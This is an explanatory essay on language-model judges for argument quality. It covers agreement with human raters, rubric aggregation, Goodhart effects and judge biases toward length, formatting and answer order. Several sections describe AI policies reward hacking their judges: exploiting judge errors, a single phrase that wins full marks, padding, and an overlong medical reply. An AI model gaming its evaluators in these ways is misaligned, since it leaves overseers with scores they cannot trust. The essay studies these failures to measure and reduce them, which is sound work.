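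On single comparisons, Llama-70B chose the same label as the crowd worker 53% of the time. Ocampo and colleagues report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate. That figure isn't comparable with kappas from other studies, because on their measure random labels get 0.29 and always answering "A" gets 0.41 to 0.44, while ordinary kappa would be about 0 in both cases. If Llama-70B used the three labels about as often as the crowd workers did, chance agreement would be about 40% and ordinary kappa only about 0.2.

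The always-"A" rule is a more useful comparison:

| Dimension | Llama-70B: same label as the crowd worker | Always "A": same label | Llama-70B: Spearman correlation with human ranking | Always "A": Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 53.0% | 48.3% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Rhetorical | 52.8% | 45.6% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Dialectical | 53.0% | 46.8% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Llama-70B beats the rule by only five to seven points on single pairs, but by a lot on the ranking. This is possible because the ranking combines about 22 comparisons per argument, so some of the errors cancel out. It's hard to know how good 53% is because each pair has only one human label, so we can't calculate how often a second crowd worker would have agreed with the first.

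More guidance in the prompt made little difference. When prompted to consider the subdimensions first, such as whether the premises were believable and relevant, Llama-70B had a Pearson correlation of 0.465, versus 0.442 with a plain prompt. But the models had to answer with only the label, so they couldn't write out this reasoning.

Some models labeled pairs consistently but still ranked the arguments poorly. Olmo2-7B gave every pair the same label in all three runs, but its ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. Mistral-22B tended to answer "B" whatever the arguments were. This matched a fair number of the human labels, because about 40% of them were "B", but it couldn't produce a meaningful ranking.

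Model judges may match human raters more closely on narrower questions. Hirsch and colleagues' citation checker and James and colleagues' overclaiming scores both agreed with people fairly well. But the samples were small and the models and measures differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Speeches and debates

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) covers longer texts. It tests 23 models as judges of 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. Expert debaters gave some of the speeches. Others came from GPT-2 or from Project Debater, IBM's debating system, and some were assembled by a program from separate arguments.

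The researchers replaced one person in a pair of raters with a model and measured how well the model agreed with the remaining person. Several models agreed about as well as the people they replaced, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed better. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score.

These measures can favor different judges. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its ranking was less like the human one. Kappa depends partly on whether a judge uses the scale as people do, while rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A harsh judge can therefore have a low kappa even if it ranks the speeches sensibly.

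The strong judges were harsh. Qwen2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Even so, five strong judges' average scores for the eight kinds of speech had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with the human averages. This is good enough for learning which kinds of speech are better, but someone who used such a harsh judge to discard everything below 3 would throw out speeches that people would keep.

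The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five strong judges rated them above the experts' speeches. Three of the judges came from other developers, so a bias toward text from a judge's own developer can't fully explain the result. But nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so it isn't clear that people would agree.

Style could account for some of the difference. The experts' speeches are transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1's are organized into paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary. GPT-4.1's speeches came out as the clearest and most coherent in Llama-3.3-70B's explanations of its scores. A single score from 1 to 5 can't show whether their arguments were also better.

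In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings on separate axes, though for a different model, Llama 3.1 405B. The model faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people rated each anonymized debate, choosing a winner and scoring 11 dimensions from 0 to 100.

The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. On most dimensions of substance, such as convincingness, evidence and originality, it scored about the same as they did.

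If GPT-4.1's speeches have the same profile, a judge that weights presentation heavily would rate them above the experts' speeches even if the arguments were equally good. This is a guess, since the studies used different models and formats. Human ratings of the 152 speeches on separate axes would test it.

### Judged reasoning and correct answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can also check whether the arguments a judge scores highly tend to lead to it. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with debates between models. One agent, the Constructor, argues for an answer, and another, the Auditor, looks for errors in the argument. A third agent reads the exchange and gives the final answer. A separate judge scores the Constructor and the Auditor from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justification and grounding in evidence. Each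 agent's total is at most 9, but a critical failure, such as invented evidence, sets it to 0.

The plan is to compare these scores with the correctness of the final answer in mathematics, factual questions and essay grading. High scores followed by wrong answers would be especially informative. They could mean that the judge was fooled or that the third agent ignored a good argument.

Keramati and colleagues have so far reported results only for essay grading, and these compare the judge's scores with the agents' confidence rather than their correctness. Confidence here means the probability a model gave to the words it generated. Its correlation with the judge's scores averaged 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Even these figures are probably too high, because the team tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each dimension.

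Confidence was more useful for finding critical failures. Given one Constructor response with a critical failure and one without, it would identify the failed one about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the Auditor. But the failure labels came from the judge, so these percentages still measure agreement between two models.

The study doesn't yet show whether answers rated as better reasoned are more often correct. A model could confidently state a common misconception, and a judge that shares it could give the answer full marks. GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers in Zheng and colleagues' older mathematics experiment.

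A strong correlation could also be misleading. The judge might solve the problem itself and then give high marks for justification to any argument that reaches the same answer. Its scores would then track correct answers very well in mathematics, but we could infer little from them about how it would score an argument about bus lanes.

### Are the axes really separate?

A model judge could match human raters fairly well on every axis even if it based all its scores on one overall rating of the argument. Its scores for logic, clarity and replies to objections would then be nearly the same. Good arguments tend to be good in several ways, so each score would still correlate with the human scores for that axis. This extreme case of the halo effect makes separate axes pointless, because the scores no longer show where an argument fails.

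Ocampo and colleagues' results are compatible with a strong halo. Llama-70B agreed with people almost equally on the three dimensions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that none was harder than the others. But agreement could also be almost equal if the model and the crowd workers each mostly gave one answer to all three questions. The researchers used a separate prompt for each dimension, which prevents a model from copying its earlier scores but not from forming the same overall impression each time. They have published the models' outputs, so it should be easy to check for a halo by counting how often the model's choice changes when only the dimension in the prompt changes.

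The most common test for a halo is the correlation between axes across many texts. A high correlation may just mean that the axes overlap, as with Govier's conditions, or that careful writers both cite accurately and draw modest conclusions. Human scores help as a comparison, preferably with different people rating each axis so that no single person's impression connects them. If a judge's scores for citation accuracy and overclaiming correlate at 0.9, and the human scores correlate at 0.3, the judge is probably adding a halo.

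Random errors in scores push the correlation between two axes towards zero. If half the variance in each set of scores is independent noise, two axes that measure the same thing will have a correlation of only 0.5. A low correlation can therefore come from careless raters as well as from raters who distinguish the axes.

**Factor analysis** looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many axes. If one variable explains nearly all the variation in the scores, the axes are in effect a single axis. In principal component analysis, a closely related method, if k axes all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variance. With seven axes, that is 91% if r is 0.9 and 40% if r is 0.3. But factor analysis starts from the same correlations, so it can't distinguish a halo from real overlap either.

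The most convincing test is to change a passage in a way that should affect its score on only one axis. Suppose a judge has Hartley's study and scores the bus-lane passage twice, once with the false 30 per cent and once with the correct 13. Only the score for citation accuracy should change. The scores below are invented, and higher is better on every axis.

| | Citation accuracy | Reply to the objection | Conclusion fits the evidence | Total |
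|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Corrected figure, judge with separate axes | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Corrected figure, judge with a halo | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The judge with a halo effect gives too little credit for the correction and adds five points for improvements the writer didn't make. Anyone reading its scores would think she had done more to answer the shopkeepers.

In this test, the judge should also rescore an unchanged copy, to show how much its scores vary by chance. Someone has to check that the edit affects only one axis. That is easy when the edit changes only a number, but a new reply to the shopkeepers might also change the passage's length, tone and clarity.

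There is some evidence that judges don't base every axis score on one overall opinion. In Henselmans and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, the judges often failed Claude's defenses on global sufficiency but almost never on relevance. A judge with a single opinion of each defense could produce that gap by applying a much stricter standard for sufficiency. However, Claude failed global sufficiency more often than local grounds, while Llama 3.3 did the reverse. A judge with one opinion and fixed standards couldn't easily produce that reversal, because it would find the same axis harder for every model. Llama's parsing errors may have contributed to the reversal, though.

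The human raters in Belluzzo and colleagues' study also seem to have scored some axes separately. They gave the model higher scores for presentation but not for most dimensions of substance, whereas a complete halo effect would have raised both.

### What agreement can't show

Since people disagree, even a perfect judge wouldn't fully agree with each of them. Suppose each person's score is the true score plus random error, and any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.5. A judge whose scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with each person's is about as accurate as one person. The judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.71 with the true scores, compared with 0.97 for the average of 15 people's scores. The Qwen2.5-72B result in *Debatable Intelligence* therefore supports replacing one rater with the model, but not replacing a panel of 15. Averaging 15 runs of the model wouldn't match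 the panel, because averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that appears in every run.

Agreement is also an average over a sample of texts, and a judge's rare mistakes matter more when someone selects for high scores. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of weak arguments. If a policy writes 16 weak drafts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, and best-of-n sampling would then choose a draft that passed. The human-rated speeches in *Debatable Intelligence* date from 2020 or earlier, so the agreement figures describe texts that nobody had optimized against these judges.

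Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In Ocampo and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with Llama-70B's but only 0.46 with human scores. The two models may share preferences that people don't have, or the human labels may be so noisy that two accurate judges would agree with each other more than with a single crowd worker. Collecting several human labels for each pair would help distinguish these explanations.

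This matters whenever researchers use one model to check another. Henselmans and colleagues had people review the cases where their two judges disagreed, which is a sensible use of limited human time. But people who review only disagreements can't find errors that both judges made. To find those, they would also need to rate a random sample of the cases where the judges agreed, without seeing the judges' scores.

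## Why a combined score can rise while the argument gets worse

Even if a judge scores every axis perfectly, combining its scores into one number can rank the worse of two arguments higher. Real judges also make mistakes, so the highest-scoring of many drafts tends to be one the judge overrated.

### The weighted sum

Most rubrics combine their criteria in a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

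score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the text satisfies criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. In their experiments an essential criterion weighed 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A text that misses an essential criterion can therefore more than make up the loss by meeting four optional ones, which are worth 1.2 together.

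Faults complicate the formula. Suppose a rubric lists four good features worth one point each and one fault worth two. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for avoiding a fault, so a blank page scores 2 out of 6, or 0.33. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics as training rewards, subtracts the fault's weight when the fault is present and divides by the weight of the good features alone, so a blank page scores 0. It also rounds negative totals up to 0, so adding more faults to a text already at 0 doesn't lower its score.

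Under any weighted sum, a gain on one axis can make up for a loss on another. This is called compensation. For example, a judge that makes no errors could score two drafts about bus lanes from 0 to 1 on axes including restraint (the opposite of overclaiming) and completeness (how much of the topic the draft covers).

| | Citation accuracy | Answering objections | Restraint | Completeness | Mean |
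|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Draft B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Draft B could easily be a revision of draft A. The writer has added paragraphs on cost, cycling and delivery vans, but some of the citations in them are wrong, and the conclusion is bolder. The combined score is 0.05 higher. Whether the argument is worse depends on the reader, but a council officer who plans to quote figures from the draft would be better off with A.

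Compensation is most harmful when easy criteria are worth as much as hard ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted-sum reward changes. Naming a relevant medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important recommendation, name a medical item without analyzing it, and still score higher.

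Belluzzo and colleagues' debating model, with its high average score and its advantage mostly in presentation, may be a milder case.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A criterion's influence on the combined score also depends on more than its weight in the rubric. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for texts that satisfy it minus its average score for texts that don't. The criterion's influence on the expected total is its weight times its gain.

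With yes/no verdicts, the gain is the share of good texts the judge passes minus the share of bad ones it passes. Suppose a judge can't open sources, and passes 95% of accurate citations and 90% of inaccurate ones. Its gain on citation accuracy is 0.05. If the same judge recognizes a clear opening claim with a gain of 0.9, tripling the weight on citation accuracy raises its influence only to 0.15, compared with 0.9 for the opening claim, and no sensible weight would make up for a judge that can't detect the fault.

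Many training systems replace the judge's verdict with a graded score based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as its answer. If some criteria raise this score more than others, the ranking of two drafts can be reversed even when the judge is right about every criterion. Suppose the score rises by 4 if the source supports the figure, by 4 if the objection gets an answer, and by 12 if the claim is clear. A draft that meets only the two criteria of substance gains 8 points, so it ranks below a draft that meets only the clarity criterion and gains 12.

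Fan and colleagues split the difference between two drafts' scores into three parts that add up exactly:

- the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain
- the effect of unequal gains
- the remaining error, which is how far each score is from the judge's typical score for a satisfied or unsatisfied criterion

In the example, the draft with more substance leads by an average of 2.22 per criterion on the first part and trails by 3.56 on the second. There is no remaining error, so it loses by 1.33 overall. On real data, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge, the scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favored the better draft, but only 86% when they favored the worse one.

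Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious fix, made rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even with the true labels available. On one dataset, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling divides by the gain, so when the judge can barely assess a criterion, rescaling amplifies its random errors along with its signal. They got better rankings by capping how far any single criterion could separate two drafts.

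They define a correct ranking as one that puts the draft satisfying more criteria first. Capping therefore brings the score closer to a plain count of satisfied criteria, which lets a draft make up for failing one criterion by satisfying another.

### Floors, vetoes and groups

Other ways of combining the scores don't necessarily help draft A:

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
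| Mean | 0.75 | 0.80 | B wins |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.79 | B wins |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 | B wins |
| Mean, with citation accuracy counted three times | 0.80 | 0.77 | A wins |
| Floor of 0.85 on citation accuracy, then the mean | 0.75 | Rejected | A wins |

The geometric mean and the minimum are often suggested as ways to stop high scores on some axes from offsetting low scores on others. Both penalize a low score on any axis, but A's lowest score is for completeness, so they penalize the more accurate draft. Counting citation accuracy three times puts A ahead, but B can tie by answering objections perfectly. Only the floor on citation accuracy rejects B regardless of its other scores. The rubric-writer has to decide which fault is unacceptable, because that choice can't be derived from a formula.

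Floors turn small errors by the judge into large consequences. If the judge's error on citation accuracy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a draft with a true score of 0.9 falls below the floor 31% of the time, while one with a true score of 0.7 clears it 7% of the time. Each extra floor also rejects more good drafts. A draft with a 90% chance of clearing each of four floors has only a 66% chance of clearing them all, if the chances are independent. And the easiest way to clear a floor on citation accuracy may be to make fewer claims that need a citation.

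A veto is a floor on a yes/no criterion. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and every other criterion. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion, but it still takes a weighted average of the dimensions, so a high score on another dimension can offset the penalty.

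*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the text meets every criterion in it. This changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a policy meets two of a group's three criteria 90% of the time each, and the third, harder one 10% of the time. In a weighted sum with equal weights, a small improvement on any of the three is worth the same. In the group, an improvement on the hard criterion is worth nine times as much as the same improvement on an easy one, because the other two criteria are already likely to be met (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). But if the policy meets each of the three only 10% of the time, an improvement on any of them is worth only a hundredth of the group's weight, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

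The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions using several of these rules. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. A model judge scored both from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
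| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the same checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Everything in one rewritten group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

A failure clause specifies a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Changing the weights made no real difference, but every rule that stopped adding up separate criteria did better than the sum. A single overall score and a version with partial credit for each group both did as well as the failure clauses, so strictness doesn't seem to be the reason. With everything in one group, however, all the model's drafts got the same reward for about two thirds of the prompts, which gave the training algorithm no basis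 for ranking them.

None of the rules restored appropriateness to its level before training. The groups are still summed, so a longer answer still tends to earn more. The result also depends on the subject. In writing tasks, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, though the study doesn't establish why. Where breadth is part of a good answer, compensation may do little harm.

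### A pass mark of 27 out of 30

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) study whether rhetorical tricks sway people who judge debates about detective stories. To ensure that the 68 debates, all written by language models, were of good quality, they had a model judge score each side from 1 to 5, in half points, on each of six criteria: written clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. A debate passed only if both sides totaled at least 27 out of 30, which the rubric labels "excellent".

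Under the rule, a side with 5 on everything else can pass with 2 out of 5 on evidence, or with 3.5 on both evidence and argumentation. Liu and colleagues don't report that any side passed this way. But in 16 of the debates, one side was instructed to use fallacies such as straw men and false dilemmas, and those debates had to meet the same rule. Either the judge marked down the faulty reasoning and the other scores made up for it, or the judge failed to detect it. The argumentation scores would show which happened.

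When a debate failed the judge's quality check, the researchers used the judge's feedback to regenerate it until it passed. This is optimizing against a judge on a small scale. It probably did little harm here, because the judge only checked quality and people gave the verdicts that mattered. If a developer used the same check to choose training examples, the model would learn from any flawed debates that passed. Requiring at least 4 on both evidence and argumentation, in addition to the required total, would stop debates that score low on either from passing, but more debates would have to be regenerated.

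The public LLM Debate Benchmark compresses judges' verdicts further, into one rating for each model. That rating can't show whether a model wins through better evidence or better prose, and it can hide which models beat which. Suppose three debaters score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on evidence, replies and style, and the judge prefers whoever is ahead on more axes. The first debater beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. If they meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry model gives them all the same strength, although every match has a predictable winner.

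### Quality, bias and noise

So far the judge has mostly been right about each axis. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fallible judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the error in a judge's score that depends on features of the text, such as length or a flattering tone. Noise is the random part, which changes if the judge scores the text again. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when the average bias in a policy's output rises during training while its average true quality stays the same or falls.

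A bias that adds the same amount to every text doesn't change which text scores higher. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this to detect hacking, comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps. If the training judge only adds a constant amount, the gap between the two curves stays the same, so a widening gap is the warning sign. But a judge's bias can grow during training even if its preferences don't change. For example, a judge that always adds a point per 500 words adds more as the policy's answers grow longer.

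The equation is hard to use because nobody can observe true quality directly. A stronger judge has its own bias and noise. If both judges are biased toward long answers, the gap between their scores can stay constant while both scores rise and quality falls.

### The best of sixteen drafts

We can use the equation to work out the effect of selection. We assume that the quality of a policy's drafts and the judge's error (bias and noise together) are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. We also assume that they are independent, so good and bad drafts are equally likely to get a lucky score. We measure everything in standard deviations of quality from the average draft.

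The variance of the score is then 1 + 1 = 2, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring draft scores on average 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50, above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so they also contribute equally to this gain. The draft is therefore only 1.25 better than average, and the other 1.25 comes from the judge's error. A judge without errors would have picked a draft 1.77 better than average.

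Selecting from more drafts raises both halves of the score. With 1,000 drafts, the winner gains about 4.58 in score and 2.29 in quality. The gain in score is always twice the gain in quality.

Averaging scores from five axes removes less error when a halo effect or a shared bias makes the errors rise and fall together. Suppose, for simplicity, that every axis measures the same underlying quality, with an error variance of 1. Picking the best of 16 drafts by a single axis would then gain 1.25 in quality. If the errors were independent, averaging five axes would cut the error variance to 0.2 and raise the gain to 1.61. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors (not between the scores themselves), the variance of the average error is (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68, and the gain is only about 1.36. Even with unlimited axes, it would stop at 1.40.

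Under these assumptions, selection exaggerates the improvement, but the chosen draft is still better than average. For the argument to get worse, the judge's errors have to favor bad drafts. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality. The best-scoring of 16 drafts then gains 2.85 in score, more than before, and loses 0.22 in quality. This could happen if a judge gives higher scores to confident detail and the policy's most confidently detailed drafts are the ones with invented figures.

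*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the judges and other checkers used for training, reports that they fail mostly by accepting work they should reject. Compared with a panel of stronger models, one weak judge had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science rubrics. Such errors favor bad drafts, which fail more criteria and so have more chances to get credit they don't deserve. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of failed criteria and wrongly fails 4% of satisfied ones, a draft that meets nine criteria out of ten averages 8.8, and one that meets five averages 5.8. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, but the better draft still scores higher. For the worse draft to come out ahead, there has to be a stronger effect, such as a feature that the judge rewards and that makes the text worse.

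Rare, very large scoring errors are also a problem. If one draft in a hundred contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will usually be a reasonable choice. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 will almost certainly contain the phrase, and its quality will be close to average.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 paper distinguishes four ways this happens, and all four apply to scores for arguments.

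- **Regressional:** Choosing a high score also chooses a lucky error, as with the sixteen drafts. This happens even if nobody tries to game the judge.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds for ordinary texts fails for extreme ones. Among short answers, the longer ones may well be better. But when a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model trained on a weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.
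- **Causal:** A feature can go along with quality without producing it. Careful writers cite more sources, but adding sources to a careless essay doesn't make its writer careful.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with different aims learns how the measure works and exploits it, such as a company that tunes its model to a leaderboard's judge.

These problems call for different responses. A second independent judge reduces regressional error, but if a judge scores a by-product of good writing instead of what makes the writing good, a more precise judge will repeat that error more consistently.

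### How far a proxy can be pushed

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy reward is hackable when a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. It is completely safe to optimize only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

The reason is that expected reward adds up over everything a policy does, as a weighted sum does over axes. Suppose citation accuracy should count three times as much as each other axis, but the rubric weights them all equally. A change that adds 0.2 to completeness and takes 0.1 from citation accuracy raises the rubric's total by 0.1 but lowers the true total by 0.1, because the loss counts three times. This happens even if the judge scores perfectly and the rubric has all the right axes, because the weights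 are wrong.

If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, the theorem doesn't rule out useful proxies that can't be hacked, and such proxies do exist. The theorem also doesn't address how long policies can be improved using a hackable proxy before anyone finds a harmful change, which can be a long time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how long. They fitted curves to the scores of their larger "gold" reward model as a policy optimized against a smaller one. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

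- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the smaller model and differ between the two methods. The α term is the improvement and the β term is the growing cost of exploiting errors. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, roughly the distance reached by choosing from 1,400 drafts. By d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

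A decline of this kind requires errors that get worse as the policy moves into unfamiliar text. The independent, normally distributed errors in the example of the sixteen drafts can't cause it, because with them quality always rises along with the score.

The curves date from 2022, and later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality also rises and then falls when developers train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, which is what we would expect if the models share some errors.

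Training on rubric rewards doesn't always improve answers before it makes them worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so a developer who waited for a peak before stopping would have stopped too late.

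## What moves a judge's score when the argument stays the same

To measure a judge's bias without knowing a text's true quality, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the quality and give both versions to the same judge. For example, they could add bold headings to the bus-lane passage without changing a sentence. If plain copies average 7 out of 10 and copies with headings average 8, the headings raised that judge's score by one point.

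In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described judges' tendency to favor answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* compared the biases of people and models, and a framework called CALM extended the list of biases to a dozen. Some, but not all, of these effects have since shrunk.

### Two kinds of test

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the version with the suspect feature minus the share favoring the other. If a judge picks the formatted version in 35 of 50 pairs, picks the plain one in 5, and calls the other 10 ties, the score is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

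In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead started with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. To test references, wording and formatting, they had a language model make the wrong answer look better and, in some tests, the right one look worse. To test length, they reused an existing set of pairs. The table shows how often three judges still picked the right answer, out of 500 pairs for each feature.

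| Judge | Invented references | Confident wording | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 76.4% |

These results have no baseline from unaltered pairs, so some of the mistakes may come from ignorance instead of bias.

Soumik's test shows which features sway a judge when quality is equal, while Yin and colleagues' test shows whether a feature can outweigh a real difference in quality. A judge can do badly on the first test and well on the second.

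### Order of presentation

To test for an order effect, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, the second time in reverse order. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on up to 21 judges in March and April 2026. Earlier studies they cite found that swapping the order changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their test, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. The effect has shrunk, but GPT-4o-mini still changed 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

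Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, because it favored the same position every time.

A judge can have a low position bias and still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders and names a different winner on 20 of them. If it picks whichever answer comes first in all 20, the first answer wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, and the position bias is 0.10. If it picks whichever comes first in ten of those pairs and whichever comes second in the other ten, the bias is 0, although the order still decides the winner in a fifth of the 100 pairs.

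Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in each of his five judges. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' test. But Soumik's pairs consisted of two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Order probably matters more when the answers differ and neither is clearly better.

The order of the texts can distort a judge's scores on any axis it scores by comparing them. This effect doesn't arise in the same form when a judge scores one text at a time.

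### Length

Norman and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they suggest that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023. They warn against applying this result to other rubrics and tasks.

Soumik tested five of the same models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. A positive score means the judge preferred the padded answer.

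| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The low correlations come from ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in much more than length, so they don't show how a judge responds to padding alone. Soumik's test isolates padding, but his sample is small, so the two negative scores could be chance, and a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated all the padding.

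The judges that favored padded answers still responded to content. When Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The length effect has become small in some judges but remains large in others. In Yin and colleagues' test, Claude and gpt-oss rarely chose a longer wrong answer over a correct one, but Gemma did so almost a quarter of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images were even more vulnerable to length than to order.

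Length mostly distorts scores for completeness, since a judge can mistake padding for thoroughness. It could also affect the score for answering objections. For example, three more sentences praising the shopkeepers would lengthen the reply without mentioning parking.

### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. He compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. The preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

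Headings and lists can make a text easier to read, so some preference for them might be reasonable. To check this, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, though two people and 30 pairs give only a rough idea of what readers want.

Yet formatting hardly affected the judges in Yin and colleagues' study. They picked the right answer at least 91% of the time, even when the wrong one had neat equations and labeled steps, probably because they could tell which answer was right without considering layout. When the content is the same, layout can decide the verdict. This matters in best-of-n sampling, which often produces drafts of similar quality.

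Formatting should affect only the scores for clarity and organization, if it affects any. A judge with a halo effect would also give a well-formatted argument higher scores for evidence and reasoning.

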